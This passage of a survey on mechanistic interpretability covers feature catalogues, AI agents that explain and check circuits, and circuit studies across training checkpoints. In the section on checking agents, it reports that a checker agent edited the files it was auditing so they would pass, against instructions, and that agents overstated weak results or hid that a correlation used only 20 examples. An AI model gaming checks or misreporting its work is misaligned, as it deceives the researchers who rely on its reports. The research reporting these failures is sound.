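Weightpedia, a smaller project by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, covers individual weights in a Python-writing model that OpenAI trained with most of its weights at zero. They remove one weight at a time and measure how much the output changes on many samples. They aim to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. This is a stricter standard than a plausible label, because other people can run the program and see it fail. Lin and colleagues report that the site so far has initial visualisations and a few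 case studies.

### How much the catalogues cover

The catalogues contain tens of millions of features and neurons but far fewer circuits. Neuronpedia has thousands of circuit graphs, but each covers a model's response to one prompt, and the site does not require any causal test. By default it shows graphs from the circuit-tracer project for Gemma-2-2B and Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Visitors can search features by label or by running a text through a model. An auditor who wanted to know how several models perform the same task would have to make and test the graphs.

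Coverage also follows researchers' interests, so different models often have different kinds of units catalogued. The entries cover SAE features for Llama-3.1-8B, transcoder and attention features for Qwen3-1.7B, and now neurons for nine models. Where the units have the same name, the dictionaries still come from different people using different training methods. Even David Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 7B do not share a numbering.

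The community tool NP-Feature-Compare displays two Neuronpedia features side by side, for example one from the base version of Gemma 3 4B and one from the instruction-following version. The user has to choose the pair, and similar examples do not show that the two features have the same effect.

Another project repeats the same experiment on each model and compares the results, which avoids having to match features. Lin and colleagues describe MechInterp-Replication, a program by Zach Goldfine that helps AI coding agents repeat published interpretability studies on other models. Goldfine first used it to replicate an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, and describes the result as a draft.

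## AI agents that explain mechanisms

Public catalogues hold few explained circuits, partly because a researcher still has to work out what each part does. Attribution patching scores a model's edges quickly, but understanding what a head contributes takes longer. The researcher looks at where the head attends, guesses its role, writes prompts on which the guess could fail, intervenes on the head, and often has to revise the guess. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) estimates that the manual analysis of four neurons in a small code-writing model took about one researcher-day.

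In 2026, several groups tried using AI agents to explain mechanisms. These agents are language models that can run experiments, read the results and choose what to do next. In the usual labelling pipelines, a model receives a fixed set of evidence and writes a description in a single pass.

### How an agent tests an explanation

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE that starts from a circuit someone has already found. It receives a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and handles the components one at a time:

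1. It writes and runs code that records the component's activations or attention patterns, without changing anything.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It designs an intervention whose result the hypothesis predicts, runs it, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis.
4. If not, it proposes another hypothesis, up to a limit of three.

If all three fail, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on.

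One of the test models computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", the same task as in the Tracr example above. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the first MLP block's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were within 0.07 of one another. It proposed that the block marks whether a token is "x". To test this, it replaced the block's output for an "x" token with its output for "c", and then did the reverse. Each swap changed the final answer almost as much as changing the token itself would have, with normalised effects of 0.97 and 0.99.

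The other component, an attention head, averages those marks over all the tokens so far. An agent described it correctly except for saying that the head attends mostly to "x" tokens. A head that did so would average mostly ones and overestimate the fraction. One proposed test was to replace the head's output with an average and check whether the damage varied with the fraction. That would show that the model needs the head, but not how the head spreads its attention, so the test would not have caught the mistake.

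### Scores on circuits with known functions

Khan and colleagues scored HyVE on 84 of the InterpBench models, whose 163 components have known functions. For each component, the agent had to choose one of five role tags and write a description. It also had to say what task the whole circuit performs. Two language models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted. A correct description scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5.

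| Model running the agent | Correct tags | Mean description score | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because the type of component narrows the choice of tag. Three of the tags apply only to MLP blocks and two only to heads. An agent that always chose the most common tag for each type would be right 64% of the time without running anything. The description scores are more informative. The best is 0.59, on circuits with an average of two components.

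The agents failed mostly at validation. On a subset of 17 components, the hypotheses from the three stronger models nearly always followed from what the agent had observed. Their tests varied much more in quality. Human raters gave GPT-5.4's test plans 1.71 out of 2 and Claude's 1.24, although the raters agreed only moderately on this measure. But nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, so many of its good plans produced no evidence.

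An agent can also get the right answer without testing anything. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the task correctly in 77% of cases, as often as HyVE did, but intervened on the model in only 15. In four cases it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. A catalogue that printed only the final descriptions would not show this difference.

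Success on these small models did not predict success on a natural one. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers, including some chosen because they look important but have little causal effect. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. Gemini, which had the best written answers on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's output correlated with the answer. Ten components of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they show that entries need checking even when the model that wrote them scores well on a benchmark.

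### Why agreement with published explanations misleads

Natural circuits have no known correct explanation to check an agent's answer against, so the obvious test is whether the agent reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and examined what the results meant.

The study used six published circuit analyses, including indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The circuits had 8 to 64 components. For each component, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 proposed three to five hypotheses at a time and chose its next experiments. It could read attention patterns, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which converts a vector from inside the model into scores for the next token. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar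 roles, and GPT-5 judged which published description each explanation matched.

The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, though rarely all of them. Claude did about as well when it was given a fixed set of results and explained each component in a single pass. On this evidence, letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently help.

Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust comparisons between an agent's explanation and the published one. One is that the published answer may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had called head 6 of layer 2 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that behaviour. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A judge comparing the agent's description with the published label would have marked the agent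 down.

Another problem is memorisation. When asked about the IOI circuit without any experimental results, Claude listed its heads by layer and number and gave their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Claude's memorisation was hard to spot from the agent's work because it did not mention that it recognised the task, usually avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. On tasks it did not openly recall, it could sometimes guess a mechanism close to the published one.

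Haklay and colleagues tested how much the evidence mattered by mixing each experimental result on IOI with a shuffled copy of itself. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled copy made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then fell sharply. The fall shows that Claude was not relying on memory alone. Before the fall, Claude could have been relying on memory or reading a pattern still visible through the noise.

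Comparing conclusions also gave the agent no credit for how it reached them. The agent tested its explanation on sentences in which both people act, or in which a company takes the place of a person, which the one-shot version could not do.

Their alternative needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Haklay and colleagues make one swap of the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ) and another of the weights that determine what they write (OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

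d(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the next-token probabilities. They then compute a silhouette score for each grouping of heads. If a head's average distance is a to the rest of its own group and b to the nearest other group, its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, that would be 0.6. A negative value means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the averages for five of the six tasks.

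| Task and model | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking, Llama-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

By this measure, the agent clearly did worse than the human researchers on three of the five tasks. On four of the five, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published groupings. The exception was IOI in Pythia-160M, where the correlation was close to zero.

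The score could help choose between runs. On the acronym task, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02, but its best run reached 0.30, above the published grouping. However, the score covers only attention heads and does not test whether the descriptions are accurate. An agent that grouped the name-mover heads correctly but labelled them "previous-token heads" would score the same as one that labelled them correctly. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

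### Finding and labelling features

Agents have also worked on features and single neurons, the units that fill most catalogues. Goodfire used agents to write its neuron descriptions. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, InterpAgent, first looks for features and then explains them. To find features for Spanish, it runs prompts in many languages and selects features that are much more active on the Spanish prompts. The first pass is very permissive. In one layer of a Gemma 2 model, it returned 3,394 candidates for Arabic and Hebrew, and a language-model judge kept six of them.

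To explain a feature, InterpAgent writes prompts that should activate it and similar ones that should not, then measures the activations. It ranks competing descriptions of the feature on seven measures and revises them for up to four rounds. In one case, a one-shot label described a feature as representing knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology, but refinement showed that the feature responded to informal French.

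It is less clear how often refinement helps. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the descriptions, a refined version ranked first for 79% of 300 features, compared with 83% of 60 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% of 1,600 for GPT-4o mini. But each feature had one original description and up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that figure, and the GPT-4o mini result is well below it. A fairer test would compare the original description with the final refined one on fresh prompts.

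Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also applied the method to neurons in one of OpenAI's weight-sparse models, like the one Weightpedia covers. They gave it prompts from 16 categories of Python syntax. In under two minutes, the method found two of the four neurons that OpenAI's researchers had identified by hand in a circuit for closing quotation marks. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotes, so that neuron did not distinguish between those two categories. The choice of categories therefore limits what the agent can find.

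*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on a narrower task. Each had to find the best feature for a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, among 131,072 SAE features in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. Every agent made three attempts at each of 20 concepts.

The agents were good at finding features that respond to the right text. The best, Kimi K3, scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating texts about a given concept from similar texts, against 98.9 for reference features selected by human experts. They did much worse at finding features that control the model's output. When Tan, He and colleagues strengthened the chosen feature and measured how far the model's replies moved towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8. Part of this gap arose because the agents could measure activations but had no tool for strengthening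 a feature before they submitted it.

### Broader automation

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious of these systems. The system uses separate agents to propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and decide on revisions. The agents can search a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies and use a library of 32 methods, each with working code and notes on how it tends to fail.

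To test Mechanist, they gave it the central claims of 16 recent papers, without the papers or their code, and asked it to design experiments that would check those claims. Three experts scored the work. Mechanist received 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 86% for analysis, between 9 and 13 points above Claude Code. The margin was smaller when language models did the grading, perhaps because the experts were better at spotting subtle errors in method. On papers about safety, the experts' average score was only 67%.

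Mechanist also made its own discoveries, including what it calls belief heads in Pythia-1B. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The model should answer "Los Angeles" if asked what James believes, and "New Jersey" if asked where the final is. Setting one head's output to zero cut accuracy on belief questions from 86% to 34%. Doing the same to another group of heads cut accuracy on factual questions from 78% to 21%, and raised accuracy on belief questions to 100%.

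These are large effects, and zeroing random heads did little. But the results don't fully justify the name "belief heads". The second group might favour facts learned in training over whatever the prompt states, whether or not anyone believes it. A prompt that stated the wrong city as fact, without mentioning James, would help to separate the two explanations. The system can run without people, but Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for judging results.

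### Agents that check findings

If agents produce more findings than people can review, other agents might check them. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent to do this for interpretability research. It reads the report, runs the code, tries to replicate the work independently, and checks whether the finding holds on a new model or new data. They tested it on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of these, ten replicating known results and ten answering open questions. The other ten were code repositories written by people.

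Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and reported 51 that the reviewers had not. Its agreement with the reviewers was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average when it could not run code. Some of the 51 extra failures may be false alarms, because MechEvalAgent ran three times and a single failing run was enough to fail a check. Only one person reviewed each project, and the reviewers were among the paper's authors.

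Some of the failures were serious. In one replication of the IOI study, an agent concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, an agent reported a key correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. Human work had problems too, such as a published repository with no code for two of the paper's experiments. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check.

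The checker also needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to catch any changes.

MechInterp-Replication, the community program that repeats studies on other models, makes a first attempt at replication easy. A user asks a coding agent, in one sentence, to replicate a named paper on a named model and submit the results to the shared repository. This can run on a laptop. Neuronpedia plans to list the replications in its directory of interpretability resources. Lin and colleagues want the program to produce reusable code as well as results, and to cover larger models. They also want its replications compared with ones that people do by hand. Until someone makes that comparison, a failed replication could mean either that the finding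 does not hold for the new model or that the agent made a mistake.

### What can be delegated

Agents can already take over proposing explanations, drafting tests and rerunning code. The cost is small. HyVE's most expensive version cost about $0.90 per component, and InterpAgent cost less than $0.13 per feature even at a leading model's prices. Models' scores on *SAEScientist-Bench* closely follow their general ability, so newer models will probably do better.

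It is not yet safe to let agents decide whether an explanation is correct. Their tests often fail to run or do not address the specific claim, and results can differ between runs. In three repeats of HyVE on 31 circuits, the share of correct task descriptions had a standard deviation of at most five percentage points for any model. That is fairly stable, but individual descriptions can change even when the average does not. Tan, He and colleagues found standard deviations in the overall score ranging from 0.4 points for one agent to 7.4 for another. It would help to run an agent several times on each component and flag the catalogue entries where the results differ.

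Human review costs far more than generating the explanations. HyVE's most expensive version could write explanations for 10,000 components for about $9,000. Bai and colleagues' reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project. If a circuit entry took as long, reviewing 10,000 entries would take 22,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. A label for a single feature should be much quicker to check, but catalogues have far more of them. At five minutes each, checking Neuronpedia's 1.3 million neuron explanations would take one person about 60 years of full-time work.

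Having people review only the entries that an automatic checker rejects would save little time at present, since MechEvalAgent found fault with nearly every project. Reviewing a random sample is more practical. Reviewing 300 entries would take 660 hours and would be enough to estimate the catalogue's error rate to within about six percentage points. But if the rate were 20%, about 2,000 of the 10,000 entries would be wrong, and the review would identify only those in the sample.

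If the catalogue stores the experiments behind each entry, an auditor who relies on 20 entries could check them in about 44 hours. Khan and colleagues argue that failed and incomplete experiments should stay visible too. Otherwise, an explanation that HyVE kept only because it ran out of attempts would look the same as one that passed its test.

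## Sweeps over training checkpoints and model sizes

Most of the circuits and explanations described so far come from finished models. A sweep applies the same analysis to many checkpoints of a training run, often in models of several sizes. It can show when a mechanism first appears and whether it lasts. It can also test an explanation, because a circuit that produces an ability should appear no later than the ability does.

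Induction heads are the standard example. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and raises its score as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the preceding token at each position. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which Olsson and colleagues tracked these heads through training. Early checkpoints predicted from token frequencies and gained nothing from repetition. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads formed, the models became much better at using earlier text, and the training loss showed a small bump.

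The heads and the improvement appear at the same time, but a third change could have caused both. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture, building previous-token information into the attention calculation so that induction heads could form within a single layer. The improvement shifted along with the heads, which is much stronger evidence that the heads caused it than the timing alone.

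### The Pythia sweep

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extended this approach from one kind of head to whole circuits. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, throughout their 300 billion tokens of training. In the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models they measured only behaviour, because circuit searches would have taken too much computation.

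The study used four tasks that small models can do: indirect object identification (IOI), Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns. In the gendered pronoun task, the model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" rather than "she". Each task had 70 or 200 examples. At every checkpoint, a program scored the edges with EAP-IG and built circuits from the highest-scoring ones. It then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, trying sizes from one edge to 5% of all edges. The experiments took at most a month on eight Nvidia A40 GPUs.

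Every model except the smallest ended with about the same performance, and models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned at about the pace of the 160-million-parameter model. But all Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, which may explain some of the similarity in timing.

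Tigges and colleagues then scored the heads in each circuit for four kinds of behaviour.

| Head type | What it does | Task | When it appears in Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continues a sequence seen earlier in the text | IOI, Greater-Than | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Raises the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | Greater-Than | At about the same time |
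| Name mover | Attends to a name and copies it to the output | IOI | 2 to 8 billion tokens |
| Copy suppression | Lowers a token that is already in the text and that the model is about to predict | IOI | Around the same time as name movers, at varying speeds |

The order in which the heads and abilities appeared fits the explanations. Greater-Than performance rose immediately after induction heads appeared, and name movers appeared during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Successor behaviour fits less well, because it later weakened while Greater-Than performance held steady. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been contributing, each with a larger effect.

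Heads of the same type can also help performance in one model and hurt it in another, which a catalogue listing only types would not show. On IOI, copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name, while those in Pythia improve it by lowering the score of the wrong name.

### What "the same algorithm" means

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost that role near the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 took on more of it. The model's performance stayed roughly level throughout.

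To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the IOI circuit of the finished Pythia-160M by hand. Name movers and copy-suppression heads act on the output, S-inhibition heads tell the name movers where to attend, and induction and duplicate-token heads supply the S-inhibition heads. For each of these three steps they calculated

share = total effect of heads of the expected types / total effect of all heads

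using path patching, and ignoring whether each effect was positive or negative. Suppose the effects of all heads on the name movers add up to 2.0 and those of the S-inhibition heads to 1.2. The share for that step is then 60%.

They applied the test to the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest, they tested every checkpoint after the circuit had formed, and in the others about a third of the checkpoints. The share for the first step stayed above 70%, and the other two were generally above 50%. None of the three shares changed sharply when heads changed roles.

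The program reselected the heads at each checkpoint, so the test allows different heads to do the same job, as a test of the algorithm should. But the test is coarse, because a share of 50% leaves half the effect to unclassified heads. For the last step, a head's induction or duplicate-token score only had to be above average, subject to a manual check. Pythia-160M's circuit also had no duplicate-token heads, while the other models' circuits did.

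The evidence that the algorithm persists comes from only one of the four tasks, IOI, in one model suite. Subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns depend mostly on MLP blocks, whose general roles researchers understand much less well than those of attention heads. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

### Circuit size and membership

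Larger models tended to have larger circuits. For each task, Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of components in each model's circuit over all checkpoints and correlated the averages with parameter count. The correlation was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for IOI and for subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the Greater-Than result is convincing by itself. The averages also include early checkpoints, where circuits mean little because the model can't yet do the task. Where circuits did grow with model size, the larger models seemed to use more heads of the same kinds rather than more specialised ones.

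The sweep measured changes in membership with the Jaccard index, which is the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union. Membership was steadier in the larger models, and circuits generally grew more similar to the final one as training went on. But components were still changing at late checkpoints, and the pronoun circuit sometimes changed a great deal. The search may have caused some of these changes, because a small change in edge scores can change which components are included in a circuit that stops at 80%.

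### Three models with a billion parameters

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads in eight to ten checkpoints each of three differently built models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token.

The test prompts were strings of random tokens in which a pair A B occurs and A later returns. Xu measured how strongly each head attends from the second A to B, and counted the head as an induction head if this was at least 50 times what an even spread of attention would give. A companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), checked the threshold by removing heads from the finished models. The heads above the threshold accounted for 94% to 100% of the loss in accuracy. But even before any heads were removed, the models got only 1% to 5% of the answers right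 on this artificial task.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training tokens | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| Induction heads at the end | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Two-thirds of them present by | 6 billion | 10 billion | 41 billion |
| As a share of training | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| All of them present by | 80 billion | 3,048 billion | 1,677 billion |
| Jaccard index of first and final circuits | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

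Xu therefore dates most of the circuit to the first 0.3% to 2% of training. The percentages are hard to compare, because OLMo 1B trained on ten times as much text as Pythia 1B. The token counts are also rough, because Xu's Pythia checkpoints jump from about 1 billion tokens to 6 billion. The heads could have formed at 2 billion, as in the earlier sweep. OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes at 20 billion tokens and already has several induction heads.

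In Pythia and OLMo, "two-thirds" also means only two heads out of three. Most of the final heads appeared early, but other induction heads were present at that stage too. The last row of the table shows that only about a third of the heads found in either the first or the final circuit were in both. OLMo's circuit gained heads and lost none. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads started at more than 150 times the attention an even spread would give, and ended at 3 times and 1 times that level.

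Xu then tested whether the heads that had lost the pattern still mattered. In Pythia, these heads had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token of any text. Removing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed but did not lower it at the end of training. In OLMoE, one of the heads had become a duplicate-token head, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Finding the earlier occurrence of a token is a step in induction, so this head had taken on a different role in the same mechanism.

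Another OLMoE head never showed the induction pattern, but removing it caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 points for random heads in the same layer. A screen based on attention patterns would miss both heads. The induction scores in HeadVis have the same weakness.

Attention sinks formed much later than induction heads in two of the models. In OLMo, the induction circuit had reached its final size by 23 billion training tokens, while attention sinks rose from 7% of all heads at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. A catalogue made between these two changes would have described the main induction heads reasonably well but misdescribed most of the other heads.

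Xu also found a possible early sign of specialisation in the participation ratio of a head's outputs,

PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the outputs' squared size that lies along direction i. The ratio is 1 for a head that always writes in one direction and 10 for a head whose outputs spread equally over ten. In Pythia 1B's strongest induction head it rose from 2.6 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, while the head passed the induction threshold only at the 6-billion-token checkpoint. But the ratio also rises in heads that go on to do other things, so it can't show what a head is becoming.

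Each of the three models comes from a single training run, and Xu expects different heads to change in other runs. But the turnover appeared in every model and at several thresholds. This result and the Pythia sweep show why a catalogue entry needs to record the checkpoint, even for a behaviour that has long been stable.

### When the output layer affects the date

Most of these mechanisms appear in the first few billion tokens, when the model is also still learning its readout, the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, show that this can distort the dates. A token's logit is h·w, where h is the final vector and w is the token's row in the readout. Between two checkpoints it changes by

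Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

so a higher logit can come from a better internal representation, a better readout, or both.

Researchers compared Pythia-6.9B's own answers with those of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's final vector. By step 512, about 1.1 billion tokens into training, the probe could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still no better than chance. Dating the ability from the model's answers would therefore put it too late, at least for recognising the subject's number.

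He and colleagues say this problem affects the head scores from the 2024 Pythia sweep. The scores for name movers and successor heads depend on the readout, which changes most between about 1.1 and 3.4 billion training tokens in Pythia. A head may therefore have carried the right information before its score rose. The date for induction heads is more reliable because their score uses only attention patterns.

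The dates also depend on training settings. In models with 31 million parameters, He and colleagues changed only the readout's learning rate. Raising it from 0.25 to 4 times its normal value moved the typical readout feature's peak from step 128 to step 32, while the final losses stayed within 0.06 of one another. The lag fades after the early period, so it does not explain a name mover that changes roles at 30 billion tokens.

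### Following features with crosscoders

A head keeps its position throughout training, but features are harder to follow, because separately trained dictionaries do not share a numbering. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations aₜ that the same text produces at each checkpoint t, and computes

f = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ + b)

âₜ = Dₜf + bₜ

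where σ keeps most features at zero. The feature strengths f are the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own matrix Dₜ for rebuilding the activations, and so its own direction for every feature. Training penalises long directions, so a feature that is absent from a checkpoint shrinks to almost nothing there. The length of the direction therefore shows when a feature forms and fades.

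Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. The crosscoders had up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and up to 32,768 for the larger. Some features existed from the random starting weights, but most began to form around step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Most features also changed direction at that point, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions.

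Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That figure understates how persistent they were, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and never faded would be present in only 21 checkpoints, or 66%.

In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (roughly 21 to 210 billion tokens), long after induction heads form. This order is expected from the induction mechanism, but the timing depends heavily on whether one tracks features or heads. Perhaps a model keeps learning features for particular kinds of repetition after the heads that can detect them have formed.

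Ge and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features, and found that more complex features tended to peak later. The correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

As with heads, different features were important at different stages of training. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M, with sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns came first, and features that mark the end of the intervening phrase came later. Three features were each the most important at some stage. At any checkpoint, removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted the task.

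Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared fewer checkpoints in more model families: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They picked checkpoints where accuracy or activations had shifted, and trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on three checkpoints at a time. For each feature, they estimated its effect on choosing the right verb at each checkpoint and expressed the three effects as shares of their total. At 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, a Pythia feature for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, while a feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

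Pythia's accuracy on the agreement tests rose from about 50% to above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off. The features that produced this accuracy kept changing, generally from detectors of particular words to detectors of grammatical categories, so accuracy can't show whether a description of the mechanism is still current. In BLOOM, shared features replaced features for single languages, although Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the other languages. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients and wrote the descriptions by hand, so the estimates and descriptions would both need further tests before being added to a catalogue.

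The choice of checkpoints can also change what a crosscoder finds. He and colleagues fitted one to the readout weights of four models, using 32 checkpoints of each. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features seemed to peak early and then decay. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%.

Computation and memory also limit the method. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that it takes about 6 hours on an A100 processor for two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model and 12 hours for three. At 6 hours per pair, comparing all 153 pairs of neighbouring Pythia checkpoints would take about 918 hours for a single layer, and features would not have the same numbering from one pair to the next. Training one crosscoder on all the checkpoints would give them a shared numbering, but Ge and colleagues note that memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

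### Larger models and later stages of training

Few developers release the checkpoints that a sweep needs, and researchers have mostly swept small models. The exceptions come mostly from the OLMo family. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used checkpoints of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to study how a more elaborate circuit emerges. The circuit lets a model classify sentences, using invented words as labels, after seeing a few examples. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads store the class of each example at its label, and about 90 later heads find the labels whose class matches the new sentence. Another two dozen heads suppress whichever label came last. Gao and Gao also trained a small transformer from scratch and found that it developed the same parts, but the part that switches the lookup on and off appeared only when training penalised unnecessary lookups.

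The largest model in these studies is Olmo 3 32B. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones at five checkpoints of the model's main pretraining stage. The error rate fell from 17.7% after 15,000 steps to 10.3% at the end of that stage, and was 7.2% in the released base model. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it or which parts compute it.

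Coverage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is thinner. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) attributes this to a lack of open models with a checkpoint for each stage of this later training, with OLMo a notable exception. By November 2026, *Represented but misread* (2026) could follow OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B through these stages. With one checkpoint per stage, researchers can compare a model before and after a stage, but they can't tell when during the stage a mechanism changed.

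Ai2 released checkpoints from within a reinforcement learning run that trained a version of Olmo 3 7B on code, which allows a closer view. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed this model for 2,400 steps. The model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe for the same information showed no clear trend. The model may have kept the information but become worse at using it, although the lack of a clear trend does not prove that. Again, the study used probes and did not trace a circuit.

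Studies that trace circuits through later training mostly find that it adjusts existing ones. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports this for a mechanism behind several biases and lists related results. In one, fine-tuning strengthened a circuit for keeping track of objects that the base model already had. In another, training on human preferences left an ability in place but bypassed it. In the second case, an entry for the base model would still describe a mechanism that exists in the finished model, but a reader could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what the finished model does.

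## Comparisons between model families

Pythia models of different sizes seem to use similar attention heads for similar tasks, but they share an architecture and training data. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models differ in both. A catalogue that covers all of them needs a rule for when two models have the same mechanism, and researchers have not agreed on one.

### What counts as the same mechanism

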